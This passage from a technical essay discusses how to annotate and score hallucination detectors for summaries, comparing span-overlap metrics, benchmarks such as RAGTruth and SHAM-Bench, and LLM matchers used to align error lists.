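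Ding and colleagues use a stricter test than the reader's opinion. If a sentence needs both the source and outside knowledge to support it, annotators label it "out-dependent" and cite a reliable web page. If a sentence or its source has two reasonable readings, they record a label for each. For example, Turkey said a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changed to "Syrian airspace". FaithBench's annotators all called this unwanted, while Ding and colleagues recorded it as either contradicted or supported, depending on what "its" refers to. With the same method, the Hadfield summary could have stayed in FINAL.

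Unclear cases still need a separate score. Seo and colleagues kept the 159 ambiguous items from their audit as a set called GrayFacts and tested models against the original yes/no labels. OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 9.4 out of 100, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the original benchmarks treated unclear cases differently. The selection also affected the scores, because the set included only cases where a strong model had disagreed with the label. Such scores are almost meaningless as a measure of a judge's ability, but the cases are worth keeping.

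### An annotation procedure

This procedure combines the strengths of these methods and adds some checks.

1. Define what counts as one error, for instance anything that would need its own correction, and try the rules on about 30 summaries. FaithBench's pilot was this size. It revealed that some passages contradicted themselves and that the annotators didn't know enough about European sports.

2. Have two people list the errors in each summary independently, before they see any suggestions from a model. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many errors are missing. If one person finds 80 errors, the other finds 70, and 56 are the same, the estimated total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. Together they have found 94, so about six are missing. The real number is probably higher, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

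3. Collect more candidates from several models, preferably ones that won't be in the test. Mix in some false candidates and hide where each one came from. Lee and colleagues used tasks with known answers for 20% of the work to catch people who simply accepted the model's decisions. Retrain anyone who accepts many false candidates, and have someone else repeat their reviews.

4. Calculate agreement from the annotators' first answers, before they discuss their disagreements.

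5. Keep the unclear cases and record the reason for the doubt, with a web page if the case depends on outside knowledge or a label for each reading if the wording is ambiguous. In the main score, ignore a judge's objections to these details. Then show how the scores change if they all count as errors.

6. Record who or what found each error. For each model that supplied candidates, remove the errors that only this model found and rank the judges again. If the order changes, the gold list is too dependent on that model.

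7. After the test, review the same number of randomly chosen false alarms from each judge without knowing which judge raised them. If many turn out to be real errors, review the rest too, add the real ones to the gold list and score every judge again.

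## Scoring highlighted spans against human highlights

A program can score highlighted spans by counting the text that both the judge and the annotators marked, whereas scoring error descriptions requires a second language model. But the span score depends on where each side starts and stops highlighting, as well as on which errors the judge found.

### Overlap measures

Let G be the set of units that the annotators marked, J the set that the judge marked, and |G ∩ J| the number that both marked. Then:

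- Precision = |G ∩ J| / |J|
- Recall = |G ∩ J| / |G|
- F1 = 2 × |G ∩ J| / (|G| + |J|)

The units can be characters, words or sentences. At sentence level, one highlighted word is enough to mark the whole sentence.

Suppose a judge finds both errors in the bridge summary, highlighting "after three years of work" and "Two workers died". One annotator highlights only "three" and "died", while another highlights "three years of work" and "workers died".

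| Gold highlights | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Character F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three", "died" | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 |
| "three years of work", "workers died" | 6/8 | 6/6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1 |

A choice by the annotator more than doubles the judge's word F1. The two annotators found the same errors, but scoring one's highlights against the other's gives a word F1 of only 0.50.

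Sentence F1 avoids this problem but has the same weakness as yes/no labels. A judge that highlighted "2019" and "construction" would also score 1, because each sentence contains an error somewhere.

Word and character measures also give longer highlights more weight. Against the second annotator's highlights, a judge that found only the wrong duration would have a recall of 4/6 and one that found only the invented deaths would have 2/6, though most editors would consider the deaths the worse error.

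Some benchmarks use intersection over union, which divides the number of units both sides marked by the number either side marked. For a single summary, this score always ranks two judges in the same order as F1, so it doesn't solve any of these problems.

### RAGTruth

Much of the research on span detection uses the *RAGTruth* dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives documents and has to base its answer on them. Six models each answered 989 everyday questions from web passages, described 1,033 businesses from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised 943 news articles. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

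The errors arose naturally, which makes the test harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned detector had a yes/no F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had written errors on request. The same detector scored only 66–69% on two sets with natural errors, including RAGTruth.

Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects highlighted the errors in each text, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of texts and 78.8% of spans. If each annotator flagged about 43% of texts, the overall rate, the text-level agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.

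The annotators sorted errors into conflicts with the source (intrinsic errors) and baseless additions (extrinsic errors), and graded each as evident or subtle. One evident conflict was the claim that a team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu, when most had gone by road. Additions that may be true still count as errors, but they carry an extra mark so that users can exclude them. Of the 2,072 spans in summaries, 175 have this mark.

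About 30% of the summaries contain an error, but the rate ranges by model from 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 65% for Mistral 7B. Even in the summaries with errors, most of the text is usually correct. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) reports that only 2.9% of characters in the 900 test summaries are inside a highlight.

In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) measured a median highlight length of five words across all three tasks. Itkin also found that an unsupported word is followed by another 90.2% of the time, which implies an average run of about ten words. A few long highlights raise the average to twice the median, and they have a large effect on any score that counts words or characters.

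Papers differ even on how much of a word must be highlighted for it to count as unsupported. Itkin requires more than half of the word's characters, while *SHAM-Bench* accepts any overlap.

Niu and colleagues measured overlap in characters. On summaries, GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 0.654 but a precision of 0.147, for an F1 of 0.241. GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 was 0.103, only slightly better than the 0.056 a detector would get by marking every character of every summary (precision 0.029, recall 1). Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data, had an F1 of 0.388.

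### SHAM-Bench

SHAM-Bench tests whether detectors work on more than one kind of text. It combines 6,461 examples from six human-annotated datasets:

- 3,640 summaries, from FaithBench, RAGTruth and the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues
- 900 descriptions of businesses, from RAGTruth
- 875 answers to questions with a source text, also from RAGTruth
- 479 translations
- 415 answers to questions without a source text
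- 152 biographies

The last two groups had no source to check against, so the researchers used GPT-5 to retrieve evidence. A detector may disagree with the annotators because it had different evidence.

The benchmark compares seven detectors. MiniCheck and AlignScore check whole sentences. PsiloQA and LettuceDetect are small models that label every token (a word or part of a word). PsiloQA was trained on GPT-4o's labels and LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's human labels. FAVA is Llama 2 7B trained on texts with inserted errors, and the "RAGTruth detector" is Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth. The seventh is GPT-5-mini, prompted to return the shortest spans that capture each error.

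The table shows span scores for the five detectors that can mark spans shorter than a sentence. The last column is the unweighted average of the scores on the six tasks.

| Detector | Questions without source | Questions with source | Businesses | Biographies | Summaries | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.239 |
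| LettuceDetect | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.482 |
| RAGTruth detector | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.518 |
| FAVA | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.381 |
| GPT-5-mini, no reasoning | 0.386 | 0.553 | 0.321 | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.498 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest average, but two of the six tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth data. Without them, its average falls to 0.397, below the 0.464 of GPT-5-mini with reasoning. At sentence level, GPT-5-mini with reasoning has the highest average even across all six tasks, at 0.691, followed by LettuceDetect and the RAGTruth detector at 0.638 each.

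Fine-tuned detectors tended to reproduce the error rate of their training data. The RAGTruth detector marked few words in every set of summaries, including those full of errors. The PsiloQA detector, trained on data in which about 96% of examples contained errors, flagged far too much in texts that were mostly correct.

Reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's score on every task, but by only 0.024 on summaries, compared with 0.207 on descriptions of businesses. The researchers also tried to improve the prompt automatically, using five examples from each task and dataset. This raised GPT-5-mini's score on summaries to 0.532 but lowered it on questions without a source and on biographies, and left the average unchanged.

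The combined score for summaries hides large differences between the three datasets:

| Detector | FaithBench | RAGTruth | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 0.225 | 0.053 | 0.547 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.307 | 0.695 | 0.559 |
| RAGTruth detector | 0.323 | 0.835 | 0.357 |
| FAVA | 0.310 | 0.761 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.333 | 0.720 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5-mini, no reasoning | 0.353 | 0.497 | 0.504 |
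| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.387 | 0.541 | 0.514 |

The BBC summaries make up 55% of the total and come from systems that predate large language models. They average 21 words, and 47% of their words are unsupported, compared with 3% in RAGTruth and 15% in FaithBench. The combined score therefore mostly measures how well detectors find mistakes that current summarisers rarely make.

### The score for flagging nothing

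Surprisingly, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, does much better than GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth's summaries. This is probably because of how SHAM-Bench scores a clean summary when a detector flags nothing. F1 is then 0/0, and the benchmark's formulas don't cover this case.

Its results do show which rule it used. If a text has no errors, any mark gives an F1 of 0 because there is nothing for it to overlap with. Yet Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 on such texts without reasoning and 0.67 with it, so leaving a clean text unmarked must earn credit, almost certainly a score of 1. If so, Qwen3-4B left 13% of clean texts unmarked without reasoning and 67% with it.

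SHAM-Bench calculates F1 for each text and then averages, so a clean summary counts as much as one with several errors. The published recall figures for RAGTruth's 900 test summaries are consistent with 204 of them containing errors. If so, the other 696 are clean, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 1 on each clean summary and 0 on the rest, for an average of 696/900 = 0.773.

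Of the detectors in the table, only the RAGTruth detector scores higher than flagging nothing would. FAVA, which the paper calls competitive on these summaries, scores 0.761, slightly below that baseline. GPT-5-mini's 0.541 doesn't show that it is worse than FAVA at finding errors, because it may have flagged more clean summaries. The same problem affects RAGTruth's questions, where flagging nothing would score above 0.8.

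Detectors that flag a lot have an advantage on the BBC summaries. About 91% of these summaries contain an error, so a detector that never flagged anything would score only about 0.09. Marking every word would give an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.91. PsiloQA's figures were 0.47 and 0.89, so it was hardly more selective than marking everything. At sentence level it ranked first on this dataset with 0.906, about what a detector would get by flagging every summary.

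Niu and colleagues avoid the 0/0 problem by pooling the characters of all the summaries before they calculate precision and recall. A detector that never flags anything then has a recall of 0. LettuceDetect scores 0.695 on RAGTruth's summaries in SHAM-Bench but 0.446 with pooled characters. SHAM-Bench counts tokens instead of characters, but most of the gap probably comes from the clean summaries. LettuceDetect's published yes/no results imply that it left about 632 of the 696 clean summaries unmarked, which alone would give it a score of 0.70.

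The RAGTruth detector's 0.835 also needs some caution. Niu and colleagues' yes/no results for their model imply that it left 633 clean summaries unmarked and flagged 112 of the 204 with errors. Even with perfect spans, it would score at most 745/900 = 0.828 under SHAM-Bench's rule, so SHAM-Bench probably tested a different version. The paper also says the training set has about 18,000 examples, but RAGTruth's training set has 15,090, and only the full dataset, including the test set, has about 18,000. This may just be loose wording, but if it is accurate, the detector was trained on the test answers.

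Pooling isn't perfect either, because a few long highlights can dominate the result. It is better to report three figures:

- pooled F1
- the share of clean summaries left unmarked
- the average F1 on summaries that contain errors

A detector that flags nothing would get 0, 1 and 0, which makes its behaviour obvious.

### Spans found in part or missed

A low F1 can mean that a detector missed the errors or that it highlighted them differently. To distinguish the two, SHAM-Bench checked how many of the annotators' spans were at least partly overlapped by highlights from GPT-5-mini with reasoning, and found 7,542 of 10,066 (74.9%) across all six tasks.

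Many of GPT-5-mini's highlights had very different boundaries from the annotators'. On average, those that were too long had 23 more words than the annotators' highlights, and those that were too short had 31 fewer. In one FaithBench summary, GPT-5-mini marked every word the annotators had highlighted, but two-thirds of the words it marked were outside their highlights, so its F1 score was 0.50.

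The 74.9% suggests that GPT-5-mini detected more errors than its F1 implies, but the measure is lenient. A highlight that covers a whole paragraph touches every error in it, so a detector that marked all the text would score 100%. A highlight may also touch the right words by chance or for the wrong reason. The figure would be more useful alongside the share of GPT-5-mini's spans that touched a real error.

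The researchers then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 missed spans into five categories:

| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Content attributed to the wrong source or person | 7% |
| Subjective language, such as "cozy" | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 of the annotators' spans shouldn't count as errors, and GPT-5-mini's highlights overlapped about 89% of the rest. However, no person checked the classification, which the paper calls approximate. Both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors. The broad "labelling error" category also includes duplicate spans and fragments along with reasonable paraphrases and inferences, and those duplicates and fragments may belong to a genuine error that the detector marked elsewhere.

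A person could check a random 100 of these spans fairly quickly. Adding some spans that GPT-5-mini found and some that only it marked would let corrections lower its score as well as raise it.

Noisy labels and different highlighting styles could plausibly change the overall ranking of detectors, although the paper argues that this is unlikely. Correcting the labels changed the order of judges in the audits by Nahum and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues, and detectors that learned from the same annotators benefit directly from those annotators' highlighting style.

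### Detectors trained to mark spans

Two detectors from 2026 were trained on RAGTruth. For the first, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on worked answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected for their high F1. They then trained it on 10,000 examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The reward was character F1, or 1 when the model correctly flagged nothing.

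This reward has the same boundary problem as the test. Dong and colleagues note that moving a highlight of a few words by a single token can cut its F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. The reward also gives the model little to learn from when every attempt at a difficult example scores 0. Their solution is a larger teacher model that comments on weak answers step by step and asks a guiding question without revealing the correct spans. The student then tries again, but extra attempts reduce its reward. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 or more counts as good enough, partly so that the student doesn't learn the annotators' mistakes. During testing, the student works alone and answers once.

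The second detector, by Yamada and Arase, is much smaller, with 0.4 billion parameters. It hides one word of the summary at a time and looks for the part of the source that best predicts the hidden word. If the best match is weak, the detector marks the word as unsupported. The match also shows the reader which part of the source to check.

The table compares them with other detectors on RAGTruth's test summaries, with characters pooled.

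| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompted models* | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.249 | 0.684 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.330 | 0.655 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.440 | 0.504 | 0.470 |
| o3 | 0.407 | 0.601 | 0.485 |
| *Models trained on RAGTruth* | | | |
| Yamada and Arase | 0.428 | 0.380 | 0.403 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.602 | 0.355 | 0.446 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.641 | 0.379 | 0.476 |
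| SOPO | 0.701 | 0.462 | 0.557 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 0.642 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

SOPO has the best overall F1 across RAGTruth's three tasks (0.633), but on summaries it is second to RL4HS, an earlier and larger detector also trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point scored 0.532 on summaries, and adding the teacher's hints raised that by 0.025. Dong and colleagues repeated the test runs but not the training, so this small gain could be partly due to chance.

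The prompted OpenAI models find more of the highlighted text than any of the trained detectors, but much of what they mark is outside the annotators' highlights. GPT-5 has the highest recall in the table and the lowest F1. These figures alone can't show whether GPT-5 raised false alarms, marked real errors too broadly or found errors the annotators missed.

SOPO's improvement on summaries came entirely from precision, which rose from 0.440 for the original Qwen3-4B to 0.701, while recall fell slightly. Some of the gain probably reflects fewer false alarms, but the model also had thousands of chances to learn how RAGTruth's annotators place their highlights. Matching their placement helps on RAGTruth's test set but is of little use to an editor. A fairer comparison would give the prompted models a few annotated examples, or have people check a sample of each detector's marks without knowing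 which detector made them.

Itkin's detector shows that scoring individual words well doesn't guarantee accurate spans. Across RAGTruth's three tasks, the area under its ROC curve was 0.840, so it usually gave an unsupported word a higher score than a supported one. But its span F1 was 0.394, compared with 0.589 for LettuceDetect. When only 5.6% of words are unsupported, flagging even a small share of the supported words can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

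Yamada and Arase's results also show why recall should be reported separately for each type of error. On summaries, their detector found 50% of the characters in evident additions but only 17% of those in evident conflicts. A conflicting word often appears in a sentence that otherwise closely follows the source, so the detector finds a strong match and doesn't flag the word. In one example, the source said a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, while the summary said it had "urged" them. The detector matched the right words but didn't flag the error.

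Conflicts account for only 34% of the highlighted characters in these summaries, so a detector can miss most of them and still score fairly well. Both errors in the bridge summary are conflicts. One of them, "three years of work", closely resembles the source's "two years of work", so such a detector could easily miss it.

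## Scoring written error descriptions against a human list

To score written descriptions, testers first have to match the judge's list with the human list. Matching by shared words works for short answers. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of names, dates or titles, a program paired each model's answers with the correct ones by word overlap, and a manual check found 3,303 of 3,313 pairs correct. Error descriptions are harder to match this way because descriptions of different errors can share many words. In one FINAL example, two human descriptions both begin "The summary is not correct because it adds", but one is about Peru and the other is about gold.

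Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore use a second language model, GPT-4o, as a matcher to compare the judge's list with the gold list.

### How the matching works

The matcher receives the summary, the judge's descriptions and the gold descriptions, but not the source. It reasons step by step, then assigns each of the judge's descriptions to one gold error or to none. Two descriptions match if they identify the same information in the summary as wrong, even if their wording and reasons differ. A description that is too vague or broad to identify one fact shouldn't match anything.

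Scoring free-text descriptions requires ignoring differences in wording. Ignoring the judge's stated reason is also sensible up to a point, since an error can have several correct explanations. In the Philips summary, a judge could correctly write either that the source mentions no investigation of Amazon or that the police investigated Philips. FINAL tests only whether the judge found the error, whereas *SummExecEdit* also grades the explanation.

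Peisakhovsky and colleagues illustrate the matching with a summary about police in Peru who clashed with squatters at a gold mine in the north of the country. The human list of errors has three entries, because the source doesn't support the mention of Peru, gold or the north.

| The judge's description | Matching gold error |
|---|---|
| The summary puts the mine in the north, but the source gives no location | The north |
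| The source reports one officer killed and ten injured, but the summary leaves this out | None |
| The summary calls it a gold mine, but the source doesn't specify the mineral | The gold |

The second description is about an omission, so it doesn't match anything, and the judge missed Peru. If the judge gives p descriptions, the gold list has g errors, and m of those errors have at least one match, then:

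- Precision = m / p = 2/3 = 0.67
- Recall = m / g = 2/3 = 0.67
- F1 = 2m / (p + g) = 4/6 = 0.67

### Repeated descriptions

Suppose the judge adds a fourth description that repeats its objection to the gold in different words. The matcher pairs it with the same gold error, so m is still 2. Precision falls to 2/4 = 0.50, recall stays at 0.67, and F1 falls to 4/7 = 0.57.

If every matched description counted as a success, precision would rise to 3/4, and a judge could improve its score by repeating the descriptions it was most confident in. Peisakhovsky and colleagues considered removing duplicates before scoring but found this less reliable for free text.

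The decompose-and-check pipeline is an exception. The same error often appears in several atomic facts, so the evaluated model merges duplicates before the list goes to the matcher.

The penalty for repeating an objection is rather harsh, since a repeat lowers precision as much as a false alarm does. An editor can skip a repeated objection in seconds, but a false one may lead them to damage a correct sentence. Reporting the number of repeats separately would be useful.

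### How well the matcher agreed with people

To validate the matcher, annotators did the same task with the same instructions on FINAL's 140 development summaries. They matched the lists that all four judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) produced with four types of prompt, which makes 2,240 lists if every combination covered every summary. On average, annotators had also made 95% of the matcher's pairs (precision), and the matcher found 92% of theirs (recall).

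The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. The matcher makes about 0.92/0.95 = 97% as many pairs as people do, so it lowers a typical F1 of 0.60 by only about 0.02. This is accurate enough to show roughly how difficult the benchmark is. However, Peisakhovsky and colleagues don't report how well two people agree on the matching, so it's unclear how many of the disagreements are matcher errors.

Newer models still need this kind of validation. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested whether three models could decide if a written code review comment identified a known defect. Their agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Code defects may be harder to match than errors in one-sentence summaries, and kappa isn't comparable with precision or recall, but this level of agreement still allows for many matching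 mistakes.

### GPT-4o as matcher and contestant

GPT-4o matched both its own error lists and those of its three competitors. If it favoured its own descriptions, it would accept human-rejected pairs more often for those descriptions than for the others'.

Even a small bias could change the ranking. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's F1 was only 0.02 higher than Gemini's. F1 is proportional to the number of matches, so crediting GPT-4o with about 4% too many would be enough to create this lead. GPT-4o would need about 14% more matches to equal Claude's F1.

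Evidence on self-preference from other tasks is mixed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models predict whether code would pass specific tests. When the code failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own work about 20 times as often as code from unrelated models. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, nearly all the judges leaned towards their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two of twelve. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of multimodal models, found relatively low self-preference in GPT-4o.

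In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, each judge checked its own answers and those of the other two models. When an answer contained the planted error, the model that wrote it was only 0.5 percentage points less likely to flag it than the other two were, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely.

Self-preference is probably a smaller problem in matching than in grading code. A model that misinterprets a programming problem may make the same mistake when it grades its own solution, while a matcher only has to compare short descriptions. This is a guess, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues could test it by using their existing human matches to report the matcher's precision and recall separately for each judge.

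Without human matches, testers can have several models match the same lists. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies this idea to medical answers by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it, so a model doesn't look biased just because its answers are good.

A matcher can also treat judges differently without favouring itself, for example if one judge writes longer or vaguer descriptions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how unequal error rates can distort a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two grading models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for Gemma and Qwen widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. An average like 0.95 or 0.92 can hide such differences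 in error rates.

### The right words for the wrong reason

Suppose a judge marks "three years of work" in the bridge summary as an error and writes that the figure in the source is four years, when it is actually two. Under FINAL's rules, this description matches the gold error and earns full credit, although an editor who followed it would replace one wrong number with another.

FINAL's matcher isn't given the source, so it can't check such reasons against it. It could therefore match descriptions that make false statements about the source. To measure how often this happens, someone could check a sample of matched descriptions against the source and report the share with a correct reason. Checking them only against the gold descriptions could reject correct reasons, because a gold description may give a different but equally valid explanation.

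*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a similar check for judges that choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether the judge's explanation identifies the specific planted error. An explanation fails if it names a different error or merely calls the other answer more accurate.

A judge may also flag the right passage without having identified the error in it. In Zhang and Beheshti's clinical tests, when models flagged both the incorrect and corrected versions of a note, they cited the relevant sentence in both 26–49% of the time on one dataset, depending on the model. A test that matches a judge's error descriptions to a human list therefore also needs corrected versions of some summaries.

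### One description that covers two errors

A judge might describe the Peru summary's errors in two sentences: the source doesn't give the mine's location, and it doesn't identify the mine as a gold mine. The first sentence covers both Peru and the north but can match only one of those errors, and the matcher might reject it as too broad. The score therefore depends heavily on how the matcher treats that sentence.

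| Treatment of the broad description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| One match | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Credit for both errors | 2/2 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

A single gold error can also cover two separate mistakes. In FINAL, one gold error covers the location of a shooting. The summary puts it at a London Underground station, while the source puts it in the car park at Shenfield station. If a judge objected separately to "London" and "Underground", the second objection would count as a repeat and lower the judge's precision, even though the two objections are different and both correct.

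If one-to-one matching affects a ranking, judges that write fewer, longer descriptions will have lower recall than a person reading their lists would expect. Testers can check by rescoring the same lists with a rule that lets several descriptions or errors match as a group. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing radiology reports, groups all findings about the same abnormality, however many sentences each report uses. With groups, testers need to calculate precision from matched descriptions and recall from matched gold errors, since dividing three matched gold errors by two descriptions would give an impossible precision of 1.5.

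Vague descriptions may get too much credit. A scorer could match "The details about the mine are wrong" to all three errors in the Peru summary, though the description locates none of them. A reasonable compromise is to credit a description for each error it explicitly names. "The source mentions neither Peru nor the north" would then count for two errors, and "the source doesn't say where the mine is" for one at most.

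*VeriPhy* (2026), which tests how well models find physical flaws in videos, records each flaw in a compound gold description as wholly found, partly found or missed. A model compares the descriptions in pairs, and an algorithm then chooses the set of pairs that covers the most flaws, using each description once. If a judge wrote "the source gives no location" and "the source doesn't mention the north", FINAL's matcher might assign both to the north and leave Peru unmatched, while the algorithm would assign the first to Peru.

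### Real errors that the gold list omits

If a judge reports a real error that is missing from the gold list, it counts as a false alarm and lowers the judge's precision. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in a translation benchmark that labels only one inserted error per text. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, and 22 were real errors that the benchmark had not labeled.

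*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) avoids this by calculating its two measures differently. Models compare each reported problem with the known error to see whether the reviewer found it. For precision, they read the paper itself and decide whether each reported problem is real. For summaries, this would mean having one judge mark another, and the two could make the same mistakes, so a person should check at least a sample.

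Checking a small sample of the unmatched errors is often enough to show how much gaps in the human list lower a judge's measured precision. Suppose a judge reports 100 errors, of which 66 match the human list. If a person checks 20 of the other 34 and finds that five are real, about 8 or 9 of the 34 are probably real, and the judge's precision is closer to 0.75 than 0.66.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues checked the matcher's decisions by hand for the cases in their error analysis, but they don't report how many of those decisions were wrong. That count would have provided a second estimate of the matcher's accuracy, based on the judges' apparent mistakes.

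### Validating a matcher on new data

1. **Write the rules before looking at any scores.** Include examples of a repeated description, a broad one and one with a wrong reason. Use a matcher that isn't one of the judges in the test, and preferably not from the same family as any of them.

2. **Collect lists from every judge and prompt in the comparison.** Leave out summaries with an empty gold list when measuring the matcher's accuracy, because there is nothing to match. Include plenty with several errors, where it is easier to pair the wrong ones.

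3. **Have two people match the lists independently.** Hide the judges' names and the matcher's answers. Their agreement shows how much accuracy it is reasonable to expect from the matcher.

4. **Calculate the matcher's precision and recall for each judge.** With 200 human matches, a recall of 0.92 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.88 to 0.96. With 50, it is about 0.84 to 0.99, which is too wide to rule out a bias that would reorder close competitors.

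5. **Look for missed pairs as well as wrong ones.** *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a project that extracts data from materials science papers, checked pairs that its matcher had proposed and, separately, pairs that it hadn't. All 19 of the high-confidence proposals it checked were correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 15%.

6. **Check the output format automatically.** Every description should appear exactly once, with a valid gold error or none. Retry failed answers. *VeriPhy* reports no score at all if more than 2% of flaws have no usable result.

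7. **Match all the lists again with a second model.** If two judges swap places, have people match their lists or report a tie.

8. **Correct for the matcher's mistakes if they are large.** *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that also works here. Suppose the matcher accepts 90% of the descriptions that people would match and rejects 95% of the others. If it matches 56% of a judge's descriptions, the corrected share is (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60. Estimate these rates separately for each judge, since Fiedler's biology example shows how badly shared rates can mislead.

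## Prompting a judge to list the errors

The simplest way to get a list of errors from a judge is end-to-end localisation, which uses a single prompt containing the source, the summary and an instruction to describe everything in the summary that the source doesn't support. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tried this on FINAL with four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

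### The prompts tested on FINAL

The researchers wrote three kinds of prompt:

- A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions. The judge should list everything in the summary that the text can't verify, describe each error briefly, ignore omissions, and answer "None" if it finds no errors.
- A few-shot prompt adds three worked examples. One summary has two errors, one has four and one has none.
- A chain-of-thought prompt asks the judge to reason step by step before it writes the final list.

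Each kind of prompt had two wordings. For example, one chain-of-thought wording let the judge choose its own steps, while the other told it to split the summary into statements and check each one. For each model, the researchers kept the wording with the higher F1 on 140 development summaries and tested it on the other 1,265. The cells below give precision, recall and F1.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
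|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 / 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.51 / 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 / 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Average | 0.61 / 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.57 / 0.60 |

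With chain-of-thought prompts, every model except Claude had an F1 below 0.60, and even Claude missed a third of the errors. Most of the average improvement over zero-shot prompts came from recall, while precision hardly changed.

Claude changed the most between the two prompts. If the test set has a proportional share of FINAL's errors, about 1,900, Claude wrote roughly 640 error descriptions with the zero-shot prompt and 1,950 with the chain-of-thought prompt. With the 1,300 extra descriptions, it found about 790 more errors, so around 60% of them were useful. An editor who wants to catch as many errors as possible would probably accept the other 40%.

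### Why precision is usually higher than recall

Precision is higher than recall in nine of the twelve combinations. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that the models report only the errors they are confident about. This fits Claude's zero-shot result, where it listed few errors and was mostly right about them.

However, under FINAL's scoring, precision is higher than recall whenever the judge's list is shorter than the gold list. A judge that combines two errors in one description also produces a shorter list, though it may have detected both.

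The exceptions are Gemini and Llama with zero-shot prompts and Claude with chain-of-thought. Claude's precision and recall differ by only 0.01. Gemini and Llama listed slightly more errors than the gold list contains, and only about half of their descriptions were right.

Worked examples made GPT-4o and Claude write longer lists of errors but made Gemini and Llama write shorter ones. One plausible reason is that the examples show how many errors to expect and how much detail counts as one error. If so, examples with unusually many or few errors could lead a judge to list too many or too few.

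### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

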